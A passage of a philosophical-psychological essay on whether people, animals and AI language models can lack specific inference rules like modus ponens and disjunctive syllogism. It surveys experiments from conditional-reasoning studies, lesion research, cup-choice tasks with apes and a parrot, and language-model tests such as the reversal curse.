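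Their account makes such a reasoner hard to describe, however, because the information in any one row must be coherent. If a row includes that it is raining, and that either it is not raining or the dam will break, then it automatically includes that the dam will break. To describe a villager who cannot draw this conclusion, Elga and Rayo would have to say that one of the premises was unavailable for the task, or that she was unsure what the sentences meant. A defender of her competence could give either explanation for any failure.

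Elga and Rayo limit this by requiring the tasks in their tables to be specific enough to capture what the agent does, but general enough to describe it reasonably systematically. If the villager missed modus ponens on fifty subjects, an observer could write fifty rows, each with a premise missing, but saying that she lacks modus ponens would explain all fifty misses at once.

Coherent rows also make long proofs hard to explain. If an agent can use the facts that A leads to B and that B leads to C for one task, it should also be able to use the fact that A leads to C. Yet people often see each step of a proof without seeing what follows from the steps together. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* therefore explains all limits on access by how a system processes its representations, as with the two machines. Wolfgang Schwarz also calls fragmentation a crude simplification, though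 a promising one. Hoek's theory that beliefs answer questions is an alternative, but Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal argue in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief* that it faces similar problems.

### Criteria for an absent ability

The case for saying that a reasoner lacks an inference is strong when all of these hold:

1. The reasoner accepts the premises and has them in mind together, and something other than the missed inference shows this.
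2. It understands the premises and the question, and no other plausible reading would make its answer correct.
3. The conclusion would be useful to it, and it has some way of showing that it has drawn the conclusion.
4. It can make other inferences of similar length under the same conditions, so a shortage of time, memory or attention does not explain the miss.
5. It misses the inference across many subjects, wordings and kinds of response, including when it only has to recognise the conclusion.
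6. Removing obstacles does not help. Only a change in the reasoner, such as training or a new component, would give it the inference.

A reasoner that meets all of these except the fifth may have a narrower gap. For example, it might be able to use modus tollens about stamps but not about circles.

The criteria test whether a reasoner can reach a conclusion by any route. If the villager gets from the rain to the broken dam by disjunctive syllogism, she passes, even though she never uses modus ponens as a single step. To show that she lacks that step, an observer would need evidence about how she reaches the conclusion. For example, she might take longer than other people, or fail when a sentence is hard to rewrite with "or".

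An average score can hide the fact that some people lack an ability, or suggest that people lack an ability they have. Suppose a hundred people each answer ten questions that require modus tollens, and 60% of the answers are right. Sixty people might have answered every question correctly and forty might have answered every question incorrectly, in which case those forty may lack the rule. Or everyone might have answered six correctly, in which case nobody lacks it altogether. An observer has to look at each person's answers to distinguish these cases.

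## Do inferential abilities come apart in people and animals?

Much of the psychology of deduction is about how adults reason with "if". In a typical experiment, participants read that if a card has a T on it, it also has a 7. They then learn either that the card has a T or that it has no 7, and say what follows. About 100% of reasoners use modus ponens in such experiments, but only about 60% use modus tollens, according to *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*. *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?* reports 94% and 59% for its own participants, and 97% and 72% for an earlier study.

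If the rates are 100% and 60%, at least 40 people in every 100 use modus ponens but not modus tollens, although both depend on the same logical fact. Children show a similar gap. In *Reasoning With Conditionals About Everyday and Mathematical Concepts in Primary School*, pupils in Cyprus got most of the modus ponens questions right and more than half of the modus tollens questions. When they got a modus tollens question wrong, they often said that nothing certain followed.

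### Why is modus tollens harder?

Lance Rips, Martin Braine and David O'Brien are psychologists who think that people reason with mental rules, much as a logic student does. Theories of this kind usually include a rule for modus ponens but none for modus tollens, so people have to reach the same conclusion in a roundabout way:

1. If there is a T, there is a 7. (Premise)
2. There is no 7. (Premise)
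3. Suppose there is a T.
4. Then there is a 7. (Modus ponens, from 1 and 3)
5. But there is no 7, so the supposition is false. (From 2 and 4)
6. There is no T.

Someone might not think to make the supposition, or might lose track of line 2 while working out line 4. On this theory, modus tollens is a derived rule for humans, just as modus ponens was for the villager who used disjunctive syllogism instead.

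Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models has no such rules. In this theory, people imagine the possibilities a statement allows and check what is true in them. *Causal conditionals and counterfactuals* illustrates this with "if there is a triangle on the blackboard, then there is a circle". The statement allows three possibilities: a triangle and a circle, a circle alone, or neither. Because working memory is limited, people start with only the first. If they learn that there is a triangle, they can conclude that there is a circle. If they learn that there is no circle, the first possibility doesn't help, so they have to think of the other two, rule out the one with a circle, and notice that the remaining one has no triangle.

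Both theories predict that some people will have modus ponens without modus tollens, and that nobody will have modus tollens alone. Line 4 above uses modus ponens, so a person who can follow all six lines must be able to use it. A person who has imagined all three possibilities has also imagined the one that modus ponens needs. If either theory is right, the villager who can use only modus tollens does not have an ordinary human mind, but she could still exist, since a different kind of mind might have a basic rule for modus tollens.

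Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater think people in these experiments are reasoning about probabilities. In their *Précis of Bayesian Rationality* (2009), "if it is sunny in Wimbledon, John plays tennis" means roughly that John will probably play, given that it is sunny. The invented figures below, for 100 days, show how this could produce a gap.

| | John plays | John does not play | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
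| Sunny | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Not sunny | 8 | 12 | 20 |

Someone who learns that it is sunny should be 90% confident that John is playing, because he plays on 72 of the 80 sunny days. Someone who learns that John is not playing should be only 60% confident that it is not sunny, because 12 of the 20 days without tennis are not sunny. The "if" statement gives them all the information they need for the first figure, but for the second they also need to know how common sunshine and tennis are.

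Oaksford and Chater found that this calculation alone predicts a smaller gap than the one in a meta-analysis by Schroyens and Schaeken. They add that hearing the second premise can make people doubt the first. If someone says the car did not start, they have probably just turned the key, so a listener will doubt that turning the key starts the car and is unlikely to conclude that nobody turned it.

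All three theories allow that people who fail to draw a modus tollens inference may still be able to draw it. According to the first two, most of these people have what they need but do not combine it, which is a limit on performance. According to the third, they may be right not to draw the conclusion. A person who could never make a supposition, or never imagine more than one possibility, would lack modus tollens altogether, but we cannot tell from average scores whether any such person took part.

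### Can an extra premise take modus ponens away?

People use even modus ponens less reliably than these scores suggest. In *Suppressing Valid Inferences with Conditionals* (1989), the psychologist Ruth Byrne told participants that if a woman has an essay to write, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to write. Of these participants, 96% concluded that she would study late. Other participants also read that if the library stays open, she will study late there, and only 38% of them drew the same conclusion.

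In classical logic, an extra premise can never make a valid inference invalid, so the people who didn't draw the conclusion seem to have made a mistake. Byrne used the result to argue against mental rules. Psychologists had found that people stop making certain *invalid* inferences when they read an extra premise, and some had concluded that people have no mental rule for those inferences. Byrne argued that, by the same reasoning, people have no mental rule for modus ponens.

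Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen, in *Human Reasoning and Cognitive Science* (2008), deny that the participants made a mistake. They think that people understand "if she has an essay, she will study late" as "if she has an essay *and nothing unusual prevents it*, she will study late". People then assume that nothing unusual is happening unless they have a reason to think otherwise. The sentence about the library gives them such a reason:

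1. If she has an essay and nothing prevents it, she will study late.
2. A closed library would prevent it. (From the extra premise)
3. So if she has an essay and the library is open, she will study late.
4. She has an essay.

We can't tell from lines 3 and 4 whether she will study late, because line 4 supplies only half of what line 3 requires. Logicians call this kind of system nonmonotonic because new information can remove conclusions as well as add them. The participants who didn't draw the conclusion were following the system's exact rules.

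*Development and necessary norms of reasoning* describes more generally how adults' acceptance of a modus ponens inference depends on how much they consider "disabling conditions", such as the closed library, that could prevent the result.

This reading explains what the participants could do more plausibly than Byrne's argument does. If they had also read that the library was open, they would presumably have said that the woman would study late, which is modus ponens with line 3 as the "if" statement. The experiment shows that people do not apply modus ponens mechanically to the words in front of them, but it does not show that anyone lacks it. It also suggests that reasoners could share the ability to use modus ponens without sharing a logic, since the participants' logic need not be classical.

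### Do people who are good at one inference tend to be good at others?

Researchers usually calculate correlations to test whether logical abilities cluster statistically. A correlation is 1 when two abilities go together perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when people with one tend to lack the other.

This method works poorly for modus ponens because nearly everyone uses it. Suppose 100 people each answer one question of each kind, and 94 use modus ponens and 59 use modus tollens, as in the pain study. The table shows the largest and smallest overlap these figures allow.

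| | Both | Modus ponens only | Modus tollens only | Neither | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest overlap | 59 | 35 | 0 | 6 | 0.30 |
| Smallest overlap | 53 | 41 | 6 | 0 | −0.21 |

In the first row, everyone who can use modus tollens can also use modus ponens, yet the correlation is only 0.30. A weak correlation between the two rules is therefore no evidence that they are independent. If all 100 people used modus ponens, the correlation would be undefined.

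People differ more on harder tasks. In *Individual Differences in Rational Thought* (1998), Keith Stanovich and Richard West reported four studies with 954 participants. The tasks included Wason's selection task and syllogisms, which are arguments such as "all As are Bs, all Bs are Cs, so all As are Cs". People with higher general cognitive ability tended to do better on both, and people who did well on one tended to do better on the other. But each task requires several inferences as well as memory and concentration. Scores on the two could correlate because both require concentration, even if the inferences were quite separate.

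Logical ability can also be partly independent of general intellectual ability. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, usually have an intellectual disability. *Logic and felicity in the face of intellectual disability* (2026) reports that participants with the syndrome interpreted "not all" correctly 86% of the time and other logical terms at least 90% of the time, compared with 99% for other adults. The tests measured understanding, so they do not show how well the participants could reason with the terms.

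### What does brain damage take away?

An injury that removed one inference and left the others would be much better evidence than a correlation. In *Prefrontal cortex and neurological impairments of active thought*, Shallice and Cipolotti explain that neuropsychologists treat brain damage, to a first approximation, as subtracting a component from a system. If a patient can still do one task but not another, the tasks probably do not rely on all the same components.

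Reverberi, Shallice and colleagues (2009), in *Cortical bases of elementary deductive reasoning*, gave simple deductive problems to patients with frontal lobe damage. Ten had damage on the left side, eighteen towards the middle and eight on the right. The left and middle groups did worse than healthy people, but the right group did not. In the left group, only patients who also had poor working memory had trouble with deduction. Patients in the middle group had trouble whether or not their working memory was poor, and they were also worse at judging how difficult a proof was.

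The researchers concluded that logical inference, memory and the ability to monitor one's own reasoning are separate components, but they did not conclude this about modus ponens and disjunctive syllogism. Their findings concern groups of patients and elementary deduction in general, so they do not show that anyone lost one rule and kept the others. The middle group's trouble with judging difficulty suggests that the ability to judge which inferences are hard can be impaired along with the ability to make them.

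In a much larger study, *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025) tested 247 patients and 81 healthy people. They found that deduction, reasoning by analogy and performance on a standard test of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) all depended on one network on the other side of the brain, in the right frontal lobe. This is evidence for a general capacity rather than a collection of separate ones.

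The deduction test had 24 questions about comparisons, such as whether Lucy is braver than Rebecca if Lucy is braver than Samantha and Samantha is braver than Rebecca. Six of the questions had no definite answer. For example, if Sarah is smarter than both Diane and Heather, Diane may or may not be smarter than Heather. Patients with damage on the right did worse on these six questions than patients with damage on the left, but not on the other eighteen.

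Vinod Goel and colleagues had earlier found a sharper contrast. Nine patients with left frontal damage had trouble with problems that had a definite answer, and nine with right frontal damage had trouble with problems that did not. Mole and colleagues warn that more than two thirds of those patients had penetrating head injuries, which often cause damage elsewhere that scans miss. If the contrast is real, drawing a conclusion and recognising that none follows are separate abilities. But neither is one of the five rules, and a test made up only of comparisons cannot show whether the rules are separate from one another.

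*Neural basis of generation of conclusions in elementary deduction* (2007) compared rules more directly by scanning the brains of healthy people. It found that inferences with "if" and inferences with "or" activated the same left frontal and parietal areas. This does not prove that the inferences depend on those areas, and Shallice and Cipolotti regard a shared area as only suggestive evidence of a shared process.

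They also describe a practical problem that helps explain why nobody has settled the matter. Healthy people differ so much on tests of frontal function that researchers can detect impairments more easily by averaging over groups. But a group average would hide a patient who had lost only modus tollens, so finding one would take a detailed case study.

### Did unschooled villagers refuse to infer or refuse the task?

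The psychologist Alexander Luria thought he had found whole communities that did not reason from premises. In 1931 and 1932 he questioned villagers in Soviet Central Asia, many of whom could not read. He told them that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. One man replied that he had seen a black bear and did not talk about what he had not seen. Villagers with some schooling usually answered that the bears are white.

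Luria's villager sounds like Harry with his ravens, but Harry accepted the general statement. The villager had only a stranger's word for it, and may have thought it wrong to make claims about bears he had never seen.

Sylvia Scribner found strong support for this objection in her work with the Kpelle people of Liberia, which she described in *Modes of Thinking and Ways of Speaking* (1977). An experimenter told one man that all Kpelle men are rice farmers and that Mr Smith is not a rice farmer, and asked whether Mr Smith was a Kpelle man. The man answered that he had never met Mr Smith. When the experimenter pressed him, he explained that if you do not know a person, it is hard to answer questions about him. His own reasoning has a familiar form:

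1. If I do not know a man, I cannot answer questions about him.
2. I do not know Mr Smith.
3. So I cannot answer questions about Mr Smith.

He used a general statement and modus ponens to explain why he would not use the experimenter's premises. Scribner also found that villagers who did answer from the premises nearly always reasoned correctly. A few years of school seem to make people willing to treat a made-up problem as self-contained and to set aside what they know or don't know about the people in it.

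So these interviews do not show that anyone lacked an inference. If a villager believed from his own experience that every dog in the next valley bites, but could not work out whether to avoid a particular dog there, he would be a far better example than the man who would not talk about bears.

### Two cups, four cups and a parrot

Researchers cannot give animals and very young children premises in words, so they test inference by hiding objects. In a task Josep Call introduced in 2004, an experimenter hides food in one of two cups and then shows that one cup is empty. Some apes, monkeys, dogs, ravens and parrots then choose the other cup. *The emergence of reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism in early childhood* (Mody and Carey, 2016) reports a version with a ball and two buckets, in which 24 toddlers aged 23 months chose the correct bucket on 78.5% of trials.

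Choosing the right cup after seeing that the left one is empty looks like disjunctive syllogism: the food is in the left cup or the right cup, and it is not in the left one, so it is in the right one. But Mody and Carey point out that an animal could succeed without this inference, by avoiding cups it knows are empty. Or it might think "maybe it is in the left cup" and "maybe it is in the right cup" without connecting the two. Seeing the empty cup would then rule out the first possibility without making the second any more certain.

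Some earlier results fit these simpler explanations. In a study by John Watson and colleagues, dogs and children searched behind three screens for a hidden object. After finding nothing behind two of them, children aged four to six sped up on the way to the third, as if they knew where the object was, while the dogs slowed down. Call and Malinda Carpenter hid a reward in one of three tubes and let chimpanzees and children aged two and a half look inside before choosing. After seeing two empty tubes, the chimpanzees chose the third without checking it only 14% of the time, and the children 5%.

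Mody and Carey designed a harder test with four cups, arranged in two pairs. An experimenter hides one sticker in each pair behind a screen, so the child cannot tell which cup has it. A second experimenter then opens one cup and finds it empty. Its partner must have a sticker, while each cup in the other pair has an even chance of having one. A child who uses disjunctive syllogism should choose the partner. A child who only avoids the empty cup, or who thinks "maybe" about each cup separately, should choose the partner a third of the time.

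Each of the four age groups had 24 children. The children also did a version with three cups, in which one sticker went into a single cup and another into one of a pair. That version requires a child to prefer a cup that certainly holds a sticker to one that might, but not to use disjunctive syllogism.

| | Chose the certain cup out of three | Chose the certain cup out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Age 2½ | 47% | 36% |
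| Age 3 | 60% | 58% |
| Age 4 | 71% | 64% |
| Age 5 | 72% | 76% |
| Griffin, a grey parrot | 83% | 94%, then 81% |

The youngest children did better than chance with three cups but not with four. They almost never chose the empty cup, so they knew it was empty. The older children did about as well when they had to infer where a sticker was as when they had seen it go into a single cup.

The last row comes from *Logical reasoning by a Grey parrot?* (Pepperberg, Gray and colleagues, 2018), in which a parrot named Griffin did the same tasks with cashew nuts. He chose correctly on 33 of 40 trials with three cups and on 15 of 16 with four. Griffin had learned English words for objects, colours and shapes, but none for "not", "or" or "if". If he was using disjunctive syllogism, then an agent can use it without having a word for "or".

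An injured foot and a preference for green had affected Griffin's choices in about 60 earlier trials with four cups. Over those trials, he might have learned to pick whichever cup was next to the empty one. To check this, the experimenters mixed 16 more ordinary trials with eight in which they hid only one nut and then opened an empty cup on the side without it. On the ordinary trials, he chose the cup next to the empty one 13 times. On the other eight, he never chose that cup; he chose a cup on the side with the nut six times and the empty cup twice. These results rule out the habit, at least for Griffin.

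### Guessing and probability

Brian Leahy and Susan Carey later proposed another way to do fairly well without disjunctive syllogism. A child might guess which cup in each pair holds the sticker and treat the guess as a fact. If a cup the child guessed turns out to be empty, the child switches to the other cup in that pair. The child then chooses at random between the two cups thought to hold stickers, and so should pick the certain cup half the time.

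Griffin was right on 28 of the 32 ordinary trials with four cups. Someone with an even chance on each trial would do at least that well only about once in 100,000 attempts. The youngest children's 36% is closer to what Mody and Carey's simpler explanations predict than to 50%.

*Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world* also argues against guessing. Suppose an infant guesses which of two objects is in a certain place and, if wrong, guesses again. Each guess has a 50% chance of being right, so the infant ends up with the right answer 75% of the time (50% + 25%). In one of the experiments, infants had to infer which object a person was choosing, and they learned which one the person preferred. Earlier research suggests that infants do not attribute a preference to someone who chooses the other object a quarter of the time, so infants who were guessing should not have learned the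 preference.

Success with four cups could also come from reasoning about probability. When one cup turns out to be empty, the chance that the other cup in its pair holds the reward rises from 50% to 100%, and a child or a parrot could choose that cup because it is now the most likely to hold the reward. Mody and Carey accept that their design cannot distinguish certainty from greater confidence. Either way, the reasoner must use what it learns about one cup to change what it expects of the other.

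The youngest children may have failed because they could not make the inference or because four cups overloaded their memory. Griffin's visual working memory is about as good as a human adult's and far better than a young child's, so his success does not settle which. Memory is probably not the whole explanation, since children of the same age also failed to use what they knew in the tube task, which had only two or three places to remember. Pepperberg and colleagues describe a similar failure in which children had to work out which of four blocks made a machine light up.

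But Jones and Call (2025), in *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task*, report that children aged two and a half chose the partner of the empty cup 72% of the time in another version of the cup task. The case that these children lack disjunctive syllogism is therefore weak.

### Two inferences from one "or"

There is better evidence that two uses of "or" come apart. Each pair of cups has exactly one treat, so two inferences are available:

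- The treat is in A or B, and it is not in A. So it is in B.
- The treat is in A or B but not both, and it is in A. So it is not in B.

Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues (2021) tested both on olive baboons in a zoo. The baboons chose one of the four cups and then chose again from the remaining three. They should try an empty cup's partner, but switch to the other pair after finding food. Four of the nine baboons passed the preliminary tests. As a group, these four did better than chance after finding an empty cup, and three of them did so individually. After finding food, those three switched at exactly the rate expected by chance.

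*Do Monkeys and Young Children Understand Exclusive "Or" Relations?*, a commentary on the baboon study, reports the same pattern in children between two and a half and four. They inferred that a treat was in B when it was not in A, but did not infer that B was empty when the treat was in A. In related work, children switched reliably only from the age of five. The two inferences are about equally short and need the same memory of where the treats went, so overload does not easily explain the difference. A habit of searching near the last place could explain it, because it helps with the first inference and hinders the second.

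Jones and Call tested 19 bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans on two versions of the task. In one, the experimenter removed the first cup, and in the other the ape chose it. Apes' performance on the two versions was barely correlated (0.05), though apes that did well on one should have done well on the other if both measured the same ability. One young orangutan did very well when she chose the first cup herself, switching pairs 8% of the time after finding it empty and 90% of the time after finding food. When the experimenter removed the cup, she switched 50% and 81% of the time, respectively.

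She might have been following a rule of staying with a pair after an empty cup and switching after a full one. In a second experiment, Jones and Call sometimes put both pieces of food in the same pair, so an ape that found food should stay with that pair. The apes did not adjust their choices well enough to show that they were reasoning flexibly. Mixing the trials also made them worse at the original task, and the researchers suspect it may have overloaded them.

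*Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, by the same researchers, reports a better result with only two cups. A chimpanzee chose a cup and then saw what was in the other one. It could keep its choice or exchange it for a smaller piece of food in plain view. Chimpanzees took the smaller piece more often when the other cup had held the food. Evidently they connected the two cups and, in this simpler setting, made the inference that the baboons missed.

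Two-year-olds can also use a logical idea in one form and not in another. *Epistemology for Beginners* gave 13 of them two tasks about a toy hidden in one of two boxes. In the first, the children learned that the toy was not in a certain box, and 11 chose the other one. In the second, a puppet said where the toy was and the children learned that this was false, but 10 still chose the box the puppet had named. Eight children passed only the first task, and none passed only the second. The two tasks call for nearly the same conclusion, but the second also requires a child to think about a statement.

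### Proto-inferences and islands

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez predicts a difference of this kind in *Thinking without Words* (2003). He argues that reasoning with "or", "if" and "not" means thinking about how one thought is related to another, which requires language. Creatures without language can still make what he calls proto-inferences.

Proto-inferences need two abilities that are simpler than using "not" and "if". An animal can use pairs of opposites, such as *present* and *absent*, in place of "not". "The lion is absent" is a complete thought about the lion, with no separate "not" attached to it. The animal can also think that one state of affairs leads to another, which takes the place of "if". An animal that has learned that gazelles at the waterhole mean the lion is absent can conclude, when it sees gazelles there, that the lion is absent, which is a proto-version of modus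 ponens.

Bermúdez's account suggests another explanation of the cup tasks. Griffin may have thought "if the nut is absent from the yellow cup, it is present in the blue one", then seen that it was absent from the yellow cup. His reasoning would be closer to modus ponens than to disjunctive syllogism. *A Continuity in Logical Development* likewise notes that a reasoner could represent the alternatives with "or" or in another format, such as a list of possible situations. An animal's choice of cup shows whether it can reach the conclusion, but not which rule it used. This matters for the cluster view because animals with different basic rules could make the same choice.

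Proto-inferences may be less limited than Bermúdez thinks. The animals he describes learn from experience what leads to what, whereas Griffin had to connect two particular cups a few seconds after watching someone hide a nut. An animal that can form such a connection for any pair of cups has something like a general "if".

In *Animal Action in the Space of Reasons* (2003), Susan Hurley argued that an animal can act for reasons on "islands of practical rationality", meaning that it may reason well about one subject but be unable to reason in the same way about another. One of her examples is Sheba, a chimpanzee who pointed to one of two dishes of sweets and always received the other. Sheba kept pointing to the larger amount and so got the smaller one. When the experimenters replaced the sweets with numerals, which she had learned to read, she pointed to the smaller number and got the larger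 reward.

In *Popperian Dogs*, Huber (2026) reviews further cases that could be islands. Pinyon jays that watch members of another group can work out which bird dominates which, using the same logic that lets us infer from "Lucy is braver than Samantha, and Samantha is braver than Rebecca" that Lucy is braver than Rebecca. A border collie that knew more than 200 names for objects heard a new name and fetched the one object whose name it did not know. But only three of six dogs passed a test that required them to rule out pictures on a touchscreen. The dogs that failed may have been poor at exclusion or unfamiliar with pictures.

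Hurley's view fits Dennett's creature, which uses modus ponens for some subjects and not others. It also implies that the question "does this animal have disjunctive syllogism?" is too crude, because the answer may be yes for food in cups and no for everything else. If an ability has to work on every subject to count, very few animals have any of the five rules, and perhaps some people lack modus tollens. If it only has to work on one subject, far fewer reasoners lack a rule.

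### Could an experiment show that a rule is compulsory?

Of the reasoners in these studies, the baboons come closest to showing that an agent can reason without a particular simple inference. They have enough beliefs about food and cups to search sensibly, but they seem to lack one of the two simplest inferences from "or". However, the five rules do not include that inference, and testing four baboons on one kind of task is not enough to show that it is missing across all subjects. Two-and-a-half-year-olds would be a better example if they lacked disjunctive syllogism in every version of the task.

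None of these studies identifies a person who reasons but cannot use modus ponens. If researchers tested 1,000 randomly chosen people several times each and found that all of them could use it, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than three people in 1,000 lack the ability. That would show how common the ability is among humans. Mental rules or mental models could explain why it is so common without implying that other kinds of mind must have it.

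Experiments also tend to exclude the people and animals who might lack a simple inference. In Jones and Call's study, five of the nine baboons and four of the 24 apes failed the preliminary tests and did not continue. A person who could not use modus ponens would probably have trouble with an instruction such as "if you think the conclusion follows, press the left button". The experimenter would conclude that the person had not understood the task and exclude their answers.

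## Which inferences do AI systems make, and which do they miss?

Researchers can test an AI system in ways they cannot test a baboon or a toddler. They can decide which facts it learns, give it the premises in writing and repeat a question in hundreds of wordings. Most of this research concerns language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Developers then train these models further to answer questions, and reasoning models also write out intermediate steps before they answer.

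### Learning "A is B" but not "B is A"

In 2023, leading language models failed at reversing facts, an inference that most people would hardly notice making. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented celebrities such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", and wrote 30 versions of a sentence about each. They trained OpenAI's model GPT-3 on these sentences. The name always came first for some celebrities, and the description always came first for others. A third group of facts appeared in both orders, so the model could learn that such facts are reversible. The researchers then asked the model about the first two groups in new words.

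| Order in training | Correct when the question kept that order | Correct when the question reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When a question described a person whose name had always come before the description in training, GPT-3 gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Models of other sizes failed in the same way, as did a model trained on more than ten times as many sentences.

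Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on facts about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent from one of these pairs, it named the child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question and one correct answer counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. This result is less conclusive because nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal facts about private individuals. But models without any such training showed the same gap.

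Berglund and colleagues found that a model like GPT-4 could infer "B is A" from "A is B" when the fact was in the prompt (the text that a user gives the model). Without the fact in the prompt, it had the same trouble as Elga and Rayo's Jack, who can say where Beatrice Ogden lives but not who lives in 23-H. So the reversal curse does not show that the models lacked the inference, because it does not meet the first criterion for an absent ability, that the reasoner has the premises in mind.

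A model's prompt works a little like Cherniak's active memory, and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, work a little like long-term memory. Smith and Jones went wrong because they failed to combine two beliefs, whereas GPT-4 needed only one fact but could not retrieve it when asked about it in the reverse direction.

A model that reversed every statement would also make mistakes. "Rex is a dog" does not imply that any given dog is Rex. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that each relation has its own inverse, and that swapping the two names may produce a claim the original fact does not support. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by using descriptions meant to fit only one person.

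### Does the remedy supply the inference?

Ordinary training teaches a model to predict each word from the words before it. A sentence that starts with a name and ends with a description therefore trains it to go from the name to the description, but not back. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found evidence that this is part of why models miss the reverse inference. GLM, a model trained partly by filling in gaps in a text, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Meta's Llama scored 0%.

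Several remedies give the model practice in the other direction. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed only the training data and raised a small model's success rate on such questions from almost zero to 50%.

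A model that now answers reversed questions may still not be inferring the answers. In one test of this, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, made up 1,000 entities and 20 relations and trained small models on nearly every fact in both directions, holding back the reverse of 200 facts. After ordinary training, the models scored near 0% on those 200, despite thousands of examples showing that the relations were reversible.

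The researchers then blanked out parts of the training sentences and trained the models to restore them. Accuracy on the 200 facts rose to about 100%, but if they never blanked out the first entity in a sentence, accuracy fell back to 0%. So the models could produce A from B only if their training had made them predict A. The models also seemed to store a fact and its reverse separately. In one type of model, the internal representations of the two were no more similar than those of two unrelated facts.

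Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could have missed a more complicated link between the two entries. If there is no such link, these models are like Joe when he has memorised that thirteen dozen is 156. They recall the right answer, so the remedy has removed the need for the inference without enabling them to make it.

The reversal curse therefore persists, at least for facts that a model learns in ordinary training. The 2026 experiments used models with up to four billion weights, which is small by current standards. A model that writes out steps may be able to get around the problem. To find Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, it could list well-known actors and recall each one's mother until it found a match.

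### Current models on modus ponens and modus tollens

In 2024, Wesley Holliday, Matthew Mandelkern and Cedegao Zhang tested language models on many inferences with words such as "if", "might" and "must". Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* that this study revealed discrepancies across a range of patterns. They then tested four reasoning models and three ordinary ones, all of which anyone can download. They gave each model 20 problems on each of ten patterns and ran the whole test three times.

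All four reasoning models got every modus ponens and every modus tollens problem right. So did two of the three ordinary models when they wrote out their steps, and the third, Llama 3.3, scored 99.2%. On simple problems, these models do not show the gap between the two rules that experiments find in people.

A model that always answered "yes" would also have scored 100% on these two rules, since every such problem was valid. But the reasoning models also rejected every instance of two invalid patterns, such as "it is raining, so it is raining and cold", so they were not always answering "yes". A harder test would include invalid arguments that people find tempting, such as inferring "p" from "if p then q" and "q". *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a set of problems that pairs modus ponens and modus tollens with invalid arguments of this kind. Twenty problems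 are also too few to rule out occasional errors. A model that got 5% of such problems wrong would still have a 36% chance of getting all twenty right, though a model without modus tollens could hardly have done so well.

Ozeki and colleagues were more interested in cases where textbook logic and everyday reasoning disagree. The table gives invented examples of five of their patterns and shows how often the models gave the everyday answer.

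| Inference | Textbook logic | Everyday reasoning | Reasoning models | Ordinary models, writing out steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is not raining. So if it is raining, the moon will fall. | Valid | Rejects it | 1.3% | 40.0% |
| You must post the letter. So you must post it or burn it. | Valid | Rejects it | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| You may have tea or coffee. So you may have tea. | Invalid | Accepts it | 36.3% | 80.0% |
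| The keys might be in the coat or the car. So they might be in the coat. | Invalid | Accepts it | 58.8% | 96.7% |
| The dam might break. So it might not break. | Invalid | Accepts it | 2.5% | 41.7% |

Few people would make the first inference, but the reasoning models accepted it almost every time. They seem to treat "if p then q" as "not p or q", the reading that McGee said English speakers do not use. The written reasoning of one model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, used this reading explicitly. The model was asked whether an "if" statement about the Eiffel Tower being in London followed from the premise that the tower is not there. It rewrote the statement with "or", found that one half was already true, and answered "yes".

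The models can partly switch to the other reading. On problems where the two standards disagree, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave the textbook answer 84% of the time and the everyday answer 9% of the time. When the instructions told it to consider what people would naturally infer, it gave the textbook answer 48% of the time and the everyday answer 49% of the time. So its first answers came partly from how it understood the question. The everyday answers used for scoring come from the literature on these patterns and from annotators who know logic, not from a survey, so the scores are only a rough measure of how closely the models match ordinary people.

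A model can also refuse an inference even though it has the rule for it. An ordinary Qwen3 model read that someone ought to recycle a bottle and denied that they ought to recycle it or incinerate it at home. Its reasons included the harm from burning plastic. Yet in the same answer it stated that if "P" is true, "P or Q" is true too. Someone who saw only the final "no" might have concluded that the model lacked the step from "P" to "P or Q". It was more like Vanna, who knows what others infer from an "and" statement but declines to infer it herself.

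AI systems have had more trouble with disjunctive syllogism, at least in formal proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) used a notation in which the rule takes an "or" statement and the opposite of one of its halves. "p" and "not p" are opposites of each other, so the rule gives "q" from "not p or q" and "p" in one step. Every model sometimes got this wrong. xAI's Grok-4 wrote that the second statement had to be the negation of one of the halves. On that reading, a reasoner would first have to turn "p" into "not not p", the extra line the villager needed to get from the rain to the broken dam.

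This is a mistake in applying the rule in a particular notation, and the model might still find the keys in the car. But the study also found that models' judgments in one task were often inconsistent with what they did in another. If a person said a step was invalid and then took it a minute later, it would be hard to say whether they had the rule. The only way to notice such inconsistencies is to test the same rule in several kinds of task.

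### When the conclusion is hard to believe

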